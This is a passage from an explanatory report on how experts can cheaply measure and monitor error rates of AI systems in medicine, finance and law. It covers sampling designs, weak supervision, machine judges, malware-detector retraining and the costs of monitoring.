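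The trained model agreed with the expert slightly more than the junior reviewers who trained it did. Of the documents that either the model or the expert called relevant, both chose 36%, compared with 32% for the junior reviewers and the expert. With only 73 relevant documents in the expert's sample, this small difference could be chance. The generative tool's 88% has a 95% range of 78% to 94%. All these results come from one heavily publicised dispute.

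### Labelling a whole archive to a guaranteed accuracy

When the organisation needs a label on every case, experts could label the difficult ones and software the rest, but the organisation then needs to know how many of the software's labels are wrong. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a way to guarantee, with a chosen probability (such as 95%), that no more than a chosen share of the final labels (such as 5%) differ from those an expert would give.

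The software labels every case and gives each label an uncertainty score. Experts then label a small random sample, which shows how often the software is wrong at each level of uncertainty. For each possible cut-off, the method calculates the highest share of wrong labels that the archive could plausibly contain if it kept the software's labels below that cut-off. Experts label every case that scores at or above the lowest cut-off where this share exceeds the limit.

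Suppose an archive has 10,000 contract clauses, the limit is 5%, and lawyers label a random 500.

| Keep the software's labels below this uncertainty | Software errors found in the sample | Estimated share of the archive wrong | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 16 | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 26 | 5.2% | 7.1% |

The company can safely use a cut-off of 20%. If 7,000 clauses fall below it, the lawyers label the other 3,000. They have already labelled about 350 of the 7,000 as part of the sample, so they label about 3,350 in all, or about a third of the archive.

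Testing many cut-offs does not weaken the guarantee. The share of wrong labels can only grow as the cut-off rises, so it first exceeds the limit at a single point. The method can choose too high a cut-off only if the upper bound is too low at that point, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Candès and colleagues tested the method on several public datasets, with the error rate limited to 5%. On news and other texts, using GPT-4o's stated confidence, the method saved 14% to 28% of the expert labels. The AI labels alone would have had error rates of 19% to 38%. With an image classifier, the method saved up to 60% of the expert labels.

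A fixed uncertainty cut-off was unreliable. Accepting every GPT-4o label with less than 10% uncertainty saved 63% of the expert labels on headlines about global warming, but left 10% of the labels wrong. When the task was to label articles by political bias, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%, while a system that learned which of the two to trust for each article saved 42%. Current models are much stronger, but the saving still depends on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

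The guarantee covers the archive as a whole, so the permitted errors could all be in one type of contract. It also applies only to a fixed collection. For cases that keep arriving, *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that sends randomly chosen cases to experts and uses their labels to limit the long-run error rate among the cases nobody reviews.

A set with up to 5% wrong labels may be good enough for training or searching, but it would be a poor standard for measuring a system that errs on 3% of cases, because the labels could contain more errors than the system's outputs.

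### Estimating an error rate from a chosen sample

Suppose a hospital's AI system produces 10,000 outputs, and a machine judge flags 1,000 of them. If 20% of the flagged outputs and 1% of the other 9,000 are wrong, there are 200 + 90 = 290 errors, and the true error rate is 2.9%. Doctors who audit only the flagged outputs will measure an error rate of 20% and miss the other 90 errors. If the judge raised fewer false alarms, the measured error rate would rise, even though the system had not changed.

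The hospital can still make use of the flags. Suppose doctors label 200 random flagged outputs and 300 random unflagged ones, and find 40 errors and 3 errors. The raw rate is 43 in 500, or 8.6%, which is also wrong. But each labelled output in the flagged group represents five outputs, and each in the unflagged group represents 30:

(40 × 5 + 3 × 30) / 10,000 = 2.9%

This is stratified sampling. The variance of the estimate adds up the chance error from both groups, each multiplied by the square of the group's share of all outputs:

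0.1² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 200 + 0.9² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 300 = 0.0000347

An estimate from a simple random sample of n outputs has a variance of 0.029 × 0.971 / n, so it would take about 810 random labels to match the precision of the 500 chosen ones. This advantage depends on how the hospital divides the 500 labels.

| Flagged outputs labelled | Unflagged outputs labelled | Equivalent number of random labels |
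|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 565 |
| 154 | 346 | 839 |
| 200 | 300 | 811 |
| 400 | 100 | 334 |
| 500 | 0 | No valid estimate |

The best split, called Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is its error rate. The hospital has to guess the error rates in advance, but a rough guess is good enough. Labeling 200 flagged and 300 unflagged outputs works almost as well as the ideal 154 and 346. Using 400 of the 500 labels on flagged outputs is worse than ignoring the flags, because only 100 labels are left for the 9,000 unflagged outputs, which make up most of the total.

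The 95% margin of error is about 1.2 points, but this is only approximate because the unflagged sample contains so few errors and each one adds 0.3 points to the estimate. There is a 5% chance that doctors would find no errors among the 300, which would make the estimate about 2%.

With 500 random labels, the prediction-powered estimator would use the flags to match the precision of about 565 random labels without them. The rest of the gain comes from choosing which cases to label, and this part can be much smaller elsewhere. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many expert labels to take where a judge predicts experts' ratings well and where it predicts them badly. Taking more labels where the judge was unreliable saved at most 12.9% of labels compared with sampling both groups at the same rate, and about 2% when the judge's quality differed less between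 the groups. Kim assumes that experts' ratings vary equally in both groups, but in the hospital example the flagged outputs vary far more.

In Kim's model, dividing expert labels badly between groups of cases can also cancel nearly all the benefit of a judge. In one example with two groups of 500 cases, 94 expert labels, 33 from the group where the judge was reliable and 61 from the other, gave the same precision as labeling 200 cases chosen at random. When 150 labels came from the reliable group, the overseer still needed 45 from the other to reach that precision, or 195 in all.

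### Giving each case its own chance of selection

An overseer can also give each output its own chance of selection instead of sorting outputs into groups. The estimate corrects the judge's scores as prediction-powered inference does, but divides each difference between an expert's label and the judge's score by that output's chance of selection. It is unbiased as long as every output has some chance of selection. Labels from active learning usually don't meet this condition, because most of its selection rules give many outputs no chance.

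The ideal chance of selecting an output for expert labeling is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on similar outputs. Nobody knows this size in advance, so the overseer has to rely on an uncertainty score. Suppose an output's score is so low that it has only a 1 in 200 chance of selection. If an expert labels it and finds an error that the judge missed, the label counts 200 times and adds 2 percentage points to the measured error rate of 10,000 outputs.

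*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows this problem with a US post-election survey. Selection based on a model trained on little data gave less precise results than random selection. The paper's method moves the selection chances towards equal chances, by an amount that depends on how reliable the uncertainty scores seem. In the survey, this did better than both random selection and the unadjusted method. If the overseer of the 10,000 outputs gave half the weight to an equal 5% chance, no label could count more than 40 times.

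Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, are less optimistic about uncertainty scores. They reran an earlier version of the method, which gave equal weight to uncertainty and random choice. On three real datasets and one artificial one, purely random choice gave margins of error about as narrow as that version did, and often narrower. An overseer without good evidence about where the judge fails would probably do better to divide cases into two or three groups and sample generously from each.

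### Choosing cases to check a machine judge

When experts check a machine judge on a small random sample, the result can be misleading, for example if the sample contains too many easy cases. Unell and colleagues use other AI models to find a more representative sample. The judge and the other models score every text. The method then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them across the whole collection. Experts label only that subset.

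Tests of the method used five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, including ratings of medical texts. On average, its estimates of agreement had 18.7% less error than those from random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. An earlier paper, *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, compared seven other ways of choosing cases and reported gains in precision of up to 41%.

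An overseer usually checks a judge only once, and the newer method beat random selection in just 53.8% of individual trials. Its advantage was greatest with very small samples, so it is useful mainly when experts can label only a handful of cases. It beat random selection in 57% to 64% of trials with five labels, depending on the measure of agreement, but in 47% to 53% with 50 labels.

The method assumes that if a subset is typical of how AI models agree with each other, it is also typical of how the judge agrees with experts. If all the models share a blind spot, the subset may look representative but contain too few of the cases that expose it.

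### Confident errors

Selection rules need some sign that an output may be wrong, such as low confidence, a flag or disagreement between models. The most dangerous errors may have none of these. For example, a legal AI system may rely on an overruled case with high confidence, and a judge model and other models with the same outdated information may all agree with it. A malware detector may give a new kind of attack a high-confidence rating of harmless, so a rule that selects uncertain cases would never send it to an analyst.

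Candès and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which a model is always wrong but confident on one group of cases and always right but unsure on another. Experts would then spend nearly all their time confirming correct labels. The random sample would still reveal the confident errors and keep the guarantee valid, but the uncertainty scores would not help find those errors.

An overseer therefore has to label a random sample of the unflagged cases. In the hospital example, suppose 50 of the 90 unflagged errors have the same cause, such as a withdrawn guideline. A random sample of 300 of the 9,000 unflagged outputs has an 82% chance of including at least one of those 50 errors. If only ten errors have that cause, the chance is 29%.

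Once a doctor has found one such error, hospital staff can search all 10,000 outputs for the withdrawn advice and label every match. The overseer can treat outputs that contain this advice as a separate group with its own weight in the next estimate of the error rate.

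## Training on rules, records and guesses in place of expert labels

An overseer may want its own model to read every output and flag likely errors. Training one can take tens of thousands of labels, more than most overseers could buy from experts even with a good selection rule. Weak supervision replaces most expert labels with cheap, noisy ones from rules, existing records or other models. This approach assumes that a model can learn more from many labels with some mistakes than from a few good ones.

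### Rules that vote

Suppose a hospital wants a model that spots abnormal chest X-rays, and it has 50,000 old X-rays, each with a radiologist's written report. *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning* (Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) describes a method in which a radiologist writes a few rules that assign provisional labels based on the text of the reports, instead of labeling every image by hand. One rule labels an X-ray "abnormal" if its report contains a word beginning with "pneumo". Another might label it "normal" if the report is short, because radiologists tend to write less about normal scans. A rule can also leave an X-ray unlabeled.

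Software applies every rule to every report. A label model then estimates how accurate the rules are and combines their outputs into a probability, such as a 72% chance that the X-ray is abnormal. A final model learns to predict these probabilities from the X-rays alone, so it can work on new X-rays that have no report yet.

### Estimating accuracy without true labels

The label model estimates how accurate the rules are from how often they agree with each other, without using any correct answers. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for this that needs only three rules at a time.

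A vote for "abnormal" counts as +1 and a vote for "normal" as −1. The product of two rules' votes is +1 when the rules agree and −1 when they disagree. In a hypothetical set of thousands of reports, these products average 0.48 for rules A and B, 0.42 for A and C, and 0.56 for B and C.

Now let a be the average of rule A's vote multiplied by the true answer, and define b and c in the same way. This product is +1 when the rule is right and −1 when it is wrong, so a rule that is right 80% of the time scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The true answer multiplied by itself is always 1, so it drops out when two rules' scores are multiplied together. If the rules make independent mistakes, and each is wrong equally often on normal and abnormal scans, then

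a × b = 0.48, a × c = 0.42, b × c = 0.56

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves a²:

a = √(0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56) = 0.6

The same steps give b = 0.8 and c = 0.7. A rule's accuracy is (1 + score) / 2, so the three rules are right 80%, 90% and 85% of the time. Scores of −0.6, −0.8 and −0.7 would fit the averages equally well, so the method has to assume that the rules are mostly better than chance.

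The label model can now weigh the votes. If half of all scans are abnormal, and A and C vote "abnormal" while B votes "normal", the odds that the scan is abnormal are (0.80/0.20) × (0.85/0.15) × (0.10/0.90) = 2.5, or a probability of 72%. A label based on all three rules is right 94% of the time, more often than any single rule.

The calculation goes wrong when rules share an error. Suppose A and C both mislabel reports containing the phrase "no pneumothorax", and are therefore both wrong on 10% of reports instead of the 3% expected by chance. Their true accuracies are still 80% and 85%, but their average product rises from 0.42 to 0.70. The formula now estimates accuracies of 89% for A, 95% for C and 81% for B. B is the most accurate rule but gets the lowest estimate, because it disagrees with A and C when they make the same mistake.

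*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme case with ten rules. Five are copies of one another and are right half the time, and the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates that the copies are right 100% of the time and the other five only 50% of the time.

The Snorkel software looks for pairs of rules that agree unusually often and adjusts for the overlap, but it can't detect a mistake that every rule makes. If the radiologist left a small nodule out of the report, all the rules will miss it, and their votes will show no sign of the error. The formula's accuracy estimates can also be wrong when rules fail mainly on one kind of case. For example, three rules that called every scan normal would always agree, so the formula would rate them 100% accurate even if a fifth of the scans were abnormal.

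### What the first systems saved

Ratner and colleagues called the general approach data programming. In one test, they used 18 rules to label 3,851 chest X-rays based on the accompanying reports. An image model trained on those labels had an AUC of 72.0, compared with 76.2 for a model trained on hand labels. AUC is the chance, in per cent, that a model ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so random guessing scores 50. On a task of finding harmful effects of chemicals in medical abstracts, a model trained with data programming had an F1 score of 45.3, compared with 47.3 for one trained on hand labels.

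Dunnmon and colleagues tried the method on chest X-rays, knee X-rays, head CT scans and recordings of brain activity. Clinicians spent less than eight hours on the rules for each task, with several hours of programming help from a computer science student. They wrote 14 rules per task on average, each about six lines long. At published reading speeds, one doctor would need about 1,360 hours to label the 50,000 chest X-rays, 440 hours for the 4,000 CT scans and 6,250 hours for the 30,000 brain recordings.

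The models trained on rules had an AUC 3.75 points lower, on average, than models trained on the full hand-labelled sets, and 8.5 points higher than models trained on a tenth of those labels. For chest X-rays and CT scans, the difference from the models trained on the full sets was small enough to be due to chance. For knees and brain recordings, the models trained on rules only matched those trained on a tenth of the labels.

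The hours saved are estimates. One person labeled the CT scans by reading the reports, and the chest X-rays already had labels that the hospital's radiologists had recorded in their routine work. A hospital with such labels may not need rules. The method also requires a useful written report for each case, which is normal in radiology but not for, say, dismissed security alerts.

A later critique found that training on just 50 good labels could match some weak-supervision methods on many standard test collections. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied in *Stronger Than You Think* that those collections were too easy. They confirmed that fewer than 200 good labels were enough on four of six older collections. But when the model had to sort online banking queries into 77 types, it took more than 1,000 hand labels to match 209 keyword rules.

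The legal task was to find eight kinds of unfair clause in online terms of service. A law graduate student wrote the rules after looking at 24 labelled examples. The best result came from a model trained first on the rules' labels and then on 200 good ones, which scored about 5 points higher than a model trained on the good labels alone.

### Language models as rule writers and labellers

Language models can now do much of the experts' work. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) describes a system that prompts a model to write the labelling rules as small programs. Many researchers skip the rules and have the model label each record directly.

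Language models can extract accurate labels from radiology reports. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), GPT-4o extracted 61,488 labels from reports on X-rays of the arm and hand, and 98.6% were correct. A label counts as correct if it matches the report, so "no fracture" is correct even if the radiologist overlooked a fracture. *More performant and scalable* (2025) found that an image model trained on such labels did about as well as one trained on labels from much costlier methods.

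The results depend on how the team treats doubtful cases, including conditions that a report never mentions. *GreenRFM* (2026) compared a language model's labels for scans with a public collection's official ones. F1 was 0.96 when the uncertain cases were left out, but 0.46 when they were counted as negative. In the second comparison, only a third of the conditions that the model marked as present were present in the official labels. A hospital that saw only the first figure would trust the labels too much.

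In law, for *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues had DeepSeek, an inexpensive open model, label 32,030 claims from UK employment tribunals as won, lost or neither. They trained models to predict the outcome from a short summary of the facts, and kept 1,128 expert-labelled claims for testing. The scores looked strong, but judges write their decisions after making up their minds, and reviewers found that the summaries gave away the result in 26% of the test claims.

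A model given only 200 telltale phrases, such as "respondents failed to", predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who read the same summaries. The experts' labels in the test set were sound, but the test overstated how well the models would forecast a new dispute because its summaries contained these phrases. The models' scores barely fell when the team removed the phrases before training, so the models had also learned something more useful. But DeepSeek picked the phrases, and a law professor agreed with its verdicts on only 53% of a sample of 30, which makes this result less reassuring.

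The evidence from finance is thinner. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) trained two versions of a search model for checking company accounts against international accounting standards, one on 1,616 matches confirmed by people and the other on 4,930 matches on which three language models agreed. The version trained on human labels had higher recall on regulations that had appeared in training (6.2% against 4.7%), and the version trained on machine labels had higher recall on new ones (40% against 36%). The paper treats the overlapping margins of error as support for using machine labels. But the test had only 25 new regulations, so the 4-point gap may come from a single regulation, and a test this small could easily miss a real difference.

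*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) also uses a large model to label tweets for training a small one. In most recent security research, however, the detector labels its own training data.

### Training on a model's own guesses

In pseudo-labelling, a model retrains on its own confident guesses as if they were true labels. The method appeals to security teams because malware changes quickly and expert labels arrive late.

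*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) starts with a malware detector trained on labelled files. Each month the detector labels the new files, using a different confidence threshold for each label. A file needs a score of roughly 96% to 98% to count as harmless but only 63% to 70% to count as malware, and the thresholds shift with the detector's average confidence. The low threshold lets the detector learn from new malware variants that it identifies with less confidence, while the high one keeps disguised malware from entering the training set as harmless.

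The table shows average monthly F1 scores for one type of detector, which combines many decision trees.

| Test files | Trained once | Retrained on its own guesses | Retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–21 | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Android apps, 2013–18 | 66.5 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| Windows programs, 2020 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Windows programs, 2018 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
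| PDF files, 2012 | 97.9 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

Guesses helped most on the Android apps, where the detector's performance had declined most, but they provided only about a third to a half of the improvement that true labels would have.

When a detector is trained on its own guesses, its errors can reinforce themselves. Suppose a new kind of malware imitates a banking app, and the detector labels it harmless with 98% confidence. The file is added to the training set with that label. After retraining, the detector labels the next file of this kind harmless with even higher confidence, and that file is added too. Researchers call this self-poisoning, and it can't be spotted from the detector's confidence scores.

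An earlier system, DroidEvolver, collapsed in this way when other researchers tested it with a realistic mix of harmless and malicious apps. Alam and colleagues ran an improved version on the PDF files, where it scored 60.8, far below detectors that had never been retrained. Another self-training method eventually flagged 92% of the harmless Windows programs from 2018 as malware. ADAPT avoided collapse, but on the older Android apps its wrong malware labels became more common over time, especially after four years. The share of harmless apps in that set that the tree-based detector flagged as malware rose from 1.0% to 2.3%.

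A few expert labels improved detection far more than the guesses did. With 50 labels a month on the files it classified with the least confidence, the same type of detector scored 81.3 on the newer Android apps and 88.7 on the older ones. Adding ADAPT raised these scores by only 0.4 and 0.7 points. On the older apps, it cut the share of malware missed from 15.8% to 9.6% but doubled the false alarms from 0.4% to 0.8%.

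CITADEL, the Android malware detector by Haque and colleagues, trains on its own guesses using FixMatch, a method designed for photographs. The detector labels a slightly altered copy of an app. If it is at least 95% confident, it learns to give the same label to a more heavily altered copy. When the heavier alteration hides a familiar sign of malware, the detector has to rely on other features, possibly new ones.

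For photographs, the alterations include rotation and changes of colour. An app's features are a list of yes-or-no entries, such as whether it asks to send text messages. FixMatch with photo-style alterations detected no malware on any of four collections. Haque and colleagues instead give each entry a 1% chance of being flipped in the light version and a 5% chance in the heavy one. The table gives F1 scores.

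| Expert labels a month | *LAMDA* | Chen-AZ | APIGraph | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, never retrained | 30.9 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 26.2 |
| 50 | 70.9 | 72.7 | 90.1 | 30.9 |
| 400 | 77.7 | 82.7 | 93.5 | 44.9 |

The jump between the first two rows exaggerates the value of 50 labels, because the detector in the second row also retrained every month on new unlabelled apps. CITADEL also began with labels for 40% of its training data, or about 34,600 apps for *LAMDA*.

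### Passing hard cases to a costlier model

A cheap model can also label the easy cases and pass the rest to a better one. In *MYTHTRIAGE*, Jung, Mittal and colleagues (2025) used this approach to find YouTube videos that spread any of eight myths about opioid addiction, such as the claim that treatment with medication merely replaces one drug with another. They wanted 1.3 million labels, one for each myth on each of 164,000 videos.

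GPT-4o first labelled 1,466 videos, and the team used those labels to train a small model for each myth. A small model passes a video to GPT-4o if its confidence is low or if it gives a type of answer that it often gets wrong. The small models passed only 5.4% of the 1.3 million decisions to GPT-4o.

| Who labels | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8,209 | $59,500 |
| GPT-4o alone | 1,240 | $21,800 |
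| Small models, with GPT-4o for hard cases | 300 | $1,282 |

The expert cost is based on the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. At $37 an hour, the lowest platform median for medicine in late 2026, the experts would cost about $304,000. At $180 an hour, they would cost about $1.5 million. The saving over expert labels is therefore larger than the 98% that Jung and colleagues report.

The combined system scored lower than GPT-4o alone on most of the myths. On videos labelled by clinical researchers, macro F1 was 0.82 to 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.68 to 0.86 for the combined system. The combined system did worst on the myth that physical dependence is the same as addiction, scoring 0.68 against 0.82 for GPT-4o alone. The small model passed 28% of the test videos for that myth to GPT-4o, but it was wrong on many of those it kept. It gets no help with cases where it is confident but wrong,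 and a malware detector that trains on its own guesses has the same problem.

### Why the finished monitor still needs expert labels

All these methods can produce a model that flags errors, but the cheap labels cannot show how many errors it misses. Suppose 50 of 1,000 contract summaries are bad. The rules catch 40 and miss ten where the contract's liability cap is worded unusually. A model trained on the rules' labels learns to catch the same 40. It appears to catch every error when tested against those labels, but a lawyer who read all the summaries would find that it catches only 80%.

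To measure that 80% within 5 points, lawyers need to find about 246 bad summaries. If 5% of summaries are bad, they would have to read about 4,900 summaries chosen at random. They could read fewer by sampling flagged summaries more heavily, as long as they also sampled the unflagged ones.

Researchers have used expert labels for testing even when they avoided them for training. The clinical researchers on the YouTube project labelled 310 videos for all eight myths. In the study by Dunnmon and colleagues, two radiologists agreed on a label for each of 533 test chest X-rays. At the published reading speed, this would take about 29 hours, more than three times as long as the clinicians spent on the rules. The radiologists also needed 200 labelled cases to check the rules as they wrote them.

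Language models can speed up this work, but experts still do part of it. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), a model extracted labels from radiology reports, and 17 specialist radiologists then checked them against the images, with three assigned to each study. The radiologists saw the model's labels as they worked, which saves time but may have biased them towards agreeing with those labels.

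Rules are easy to update when standards change. If a new guideline lowers the size at which a lung nodule counts as abnormal, a radiologist can edit one rule, and software can relabel all 50,000 training scans. But a radiologist still has to recheck the test scans that the change could affect.

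## Which professions get adequately monitored AI

Few organisations publish how many expert labels they collect on their AI systems, so nobody can rank the professions directly by how well they monitor AI. The cost of a year's monitoring shows who could afford it, and surveys, regulations and court decisions give some idea of who actually monitors.

### The cost of a year's monitoring

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system in five specialties and wants to know the error rate in each one every quarter. The prices here are an illustration, not a measured cost:

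395 labels × 2 experts × $30 × 4 quarters × 5 specialties = $474,000 a year

With some help from a mediocre machine judge, 395 expert labels are enough to estimate an error rate near 5% to within 2 percentage points. Two experts label each case, and the $30 covers one expert's time plus a share of recruitment, adjudication and the vendor's markup.

This budget is too small to reliably catch a rise from 5% to 8%, which the hospital would notice only about 45% of the time. To have an 80% chance of catching it, the hospital would need about 900 labels per specialty each quarter, which would cost about $1.1 million a year.

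The number of labels hardly depends on how often doctors use the system, so the cost per use falls as use grows.

| Uses a year | Monitoring cost per use |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | $47.40 |
| 100,000 | $4.74 |
| 1 million | $0.47 |
| 10 million | $0.05 |

If each use saves a doctor ten minutes at $150 an hour, it saves $25. A hospital group with a million uses would spend about 2% of that saving on monitoring. A hospital with fewer than about 19,000 uses would spend more on monitoring than the system saved. A vendor that sells to hundreds of hospitals could reach ten million uses and spend 5 cents per use on monitoring.

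Buyers may not anticipate this cost. Idoko and colleagues cite a warning from Rayscape, a radiology AI company, that many vendors calculate the return on an AI system from the cost of deploying the algorithm alone, leaving out continuous performance monitoring, among other things. In Idoko and colleagues' own case study, a tool that finds blocked arteries in the brain on CT scans breaks even at about 3,992 patients a year. If a hospital also had to pay one specialty's full $94,800 share of the illustrative budget, its costs would rise by about $24 per patient at that volume, and it would need more patients to break even.

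A small hospital can spend less. With 10,000 uses a year, each specialty produces 500 outputs a quarter, so 395 labels would cover almost four in five. If the hospital only wants to know how many of those 500 were wrong, 221 labels are enough, and the annual cost falls to about $265,000, or $27 per use. It could also check all the specialties together once a year for $23,700, but then a fault could last for a year before anyone measured it, and a high error rate in one specialty might barely affect the average.

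Small law firms face higher costs because contracts take a long time to read. If a lawyer needs two hours to check a contract summary, at $141 an hour, each expert judgement costs $282 instead of $30. The same programme would then cost about $4.5 million and take 31,600 hours a year. That is the working time of about 20 lawyers, more than most law firms employ.

### Sharing labels

Small users could pool their labels. Suppose 40 hospitals use the same version of a system, and each labels 50 random outputs per specialty every quarter. Each hospital spends $60,000 a year, or $6 per use at 10,000 uses a year. Together they collect 2,000 labels per specialty each quarter, enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to about 7% across the group. They would have a good chance of noticing if a software update made the system worse everywhere.

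Pooled figures can hide a problem at one hospital. If its error rate tripled to 15%, the group's rate would rise only from 5% to 5.25%. The hospital's own 50 labels are more useful for detecting the change. If it investigates whenever it finds six or more errors, it has a 78% chance of catching the rise and a 4% chance of a false alarm. Across 40 hospitals and five specialties, that means about eight false alarms a quarter. A hospital could check each alarm by labelling another 50 outputs for $3,000.

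Each hospital could label its own cases and send only the results, without exchanging patient records. The hospitals would need common labeling guidelines, or one with strict doctors would appear to have a bad AI system. The American College of Radiology has started a similar registry, Assess-AI, which compares AI findings with radiologists' reports.

Pooling may be harder in law, because firms compete for clients and may not want rivals to learn their error rates. A vendor could run the pool and spread the cost over all its customers, but it would then be judging its own product.

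### Medicine

Hospitals provide the best survey evidence. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed an American Hospital Association survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records, for example to estimate which patients were likely to deteriorate. Of these hospitals, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, and 58% had done so for all or most.

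The 79% figure probably overstates how many hospitals monitor their AI regularly, because a single check after launch counts. The survey asked one person at each hospital, usually the chief information officer, and 18% said they did not know. About half the hospitals did not respond. The survey did not ask how many cases each hospital had checked, so one that checked 20 counts the same as one that checked 2,000.

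| Hospitals that use predictive AI | Share that evaluated or monitored it after launch |
|---|---|
| Independent | 38% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% |
| Government-owned | 48% |
| Non-profit | 56% |
| For-profit | 81% |

These shares seem to count only hospitals that checked all or most of their models, since they fit an overall figure of 58%. The gap between independent hospitals and those in a system is 24 points, twice the gap between small and large hospitals. A system can use one monitoring plan and one team for all its hospitals, which would explain why membership matters more than the number of beds. Large chains own many for-profit hospitals, and a chain's head office may set the policy for all of its hospitals.

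However, the survey provides little evidence about the cost of expert labels. In 2024, about nine in ten hospitals that used predictive AI used it to predict inpatients' health, and hospitals often learn from their own records within days whether such predictions came true. The survey's list of uses omitted reading scans and writing clinical notes, which are harder to check without an expert.

A University of Minnesota study of the previous year's survey found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested their accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to run these tests. Healthcare Dive reports that rural hospitals and those in deprived areas were less likely to use predictive models at all, so their patients are less exposed to unmonitored AI but also less likely to benefit from AI.

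Regulators mostly rely on manufacturers to collect evidence after approval. US law requires a manufacturer to tell the Food and Drug Administration if its device may have caused a death or serious injury, but the manufacturer can report only what somebody notices and passes on. Congress has also exempted some software that gives doctors recommendations, if the doctor can review the basis for them. European Union law requires medical device manufacturers to plan how they will collect and review safety data after a sale, but it does not specify how many expert labels they need.

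### Finance

Banks have monitored statistical models for decades, but current US guidance does not require them to. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and two other banking regulators issued *Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. It discusses how to validate and monitor models, including by comparing their predictions with outcomes. But it sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

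The April guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, the systems whose errors are most likely to need an expert's judgement. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage these systems under general expectations for risk management.

In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework that mainly covers generative AI and agents. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. It suggests stronger controls where a failure could do more damage, so a simple program that can start payments may need closer oversight than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

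According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare failures that could cause serious harm. It leaves the metrics and thresholds to each bank and creates no enforceable requirements. Rare failures would be expensive to measure. To show that a fault affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 outputs, experts would need to check 3,000 outputs and find no fault in any of them. If two experts labeled each output at $30 per label, one such check of one group would cost $180,000.

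*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask banks about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for state examiners, whose agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. These questions may lead banks to monitor their AI more, but a bank can have a governance committee and a kill switch without having labelled any recent outputs.

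Mortgage lenders follow much more specific rules, including monthly reviews of a random sample of loans. Fannie Mae can impose these rules because it buys the loans, and it has a strong reason to, since it can lose money if borrowers default. The rules cover loans underwritten by software, but the reviews measure defects only in approved loans, so they do not show whether the software wrongly rejected applicants.

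AI that detects card fraud may be the closest to being adequately monitored, at least for the fraud it misses. Cardholders' disputes give banks free labels, and banks process enough payments to detect even small changes. But disputes arrive late and don't cover blocked payments, so a bank can know fairly well how much fraud got through two months ago without knowing how many customers it wrongly turned away.

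### Law

Lawyers have a duty to check each piece of work AI does for them, but not to measure the tool's error rate. The American Bar Association advised lawyers in its 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI that how much they need to verify AI output depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, but the duties of competence and supervision it interprets are binding under state rules.

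A lawyer who carefully checks an AI-written memo has done most of the work of labelling it. If the firm recorded every correction, it could estimate an error rate for little extra money. The estimate would be too low, because lawyers who see the AI's draft first will miss some errors. They may also check important work more closely than routine work. Even so, a sudden rise in corrections would give the firm a reason to investigate. There seems to be no survey of law firms comparable to the hospital surveys, so it is hard to know how many keep such records.

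Courts punish a narrow kind of AI mistake. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings and imposed some larger fines. Opponents and judges have good reason to look for these errors, but they have little reason to look for omissions from a contract summary that only the client reads.

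Fines of this size also give a firm little financial reason to measure error rates, since $5,000 is about 1% of the illustrative monitoring budget. Damage to a lawyer's reputation may be a stronger deterrent, but a lawyer can avoid that damage by checking citations before filing, without learning how often the tool is wrong.

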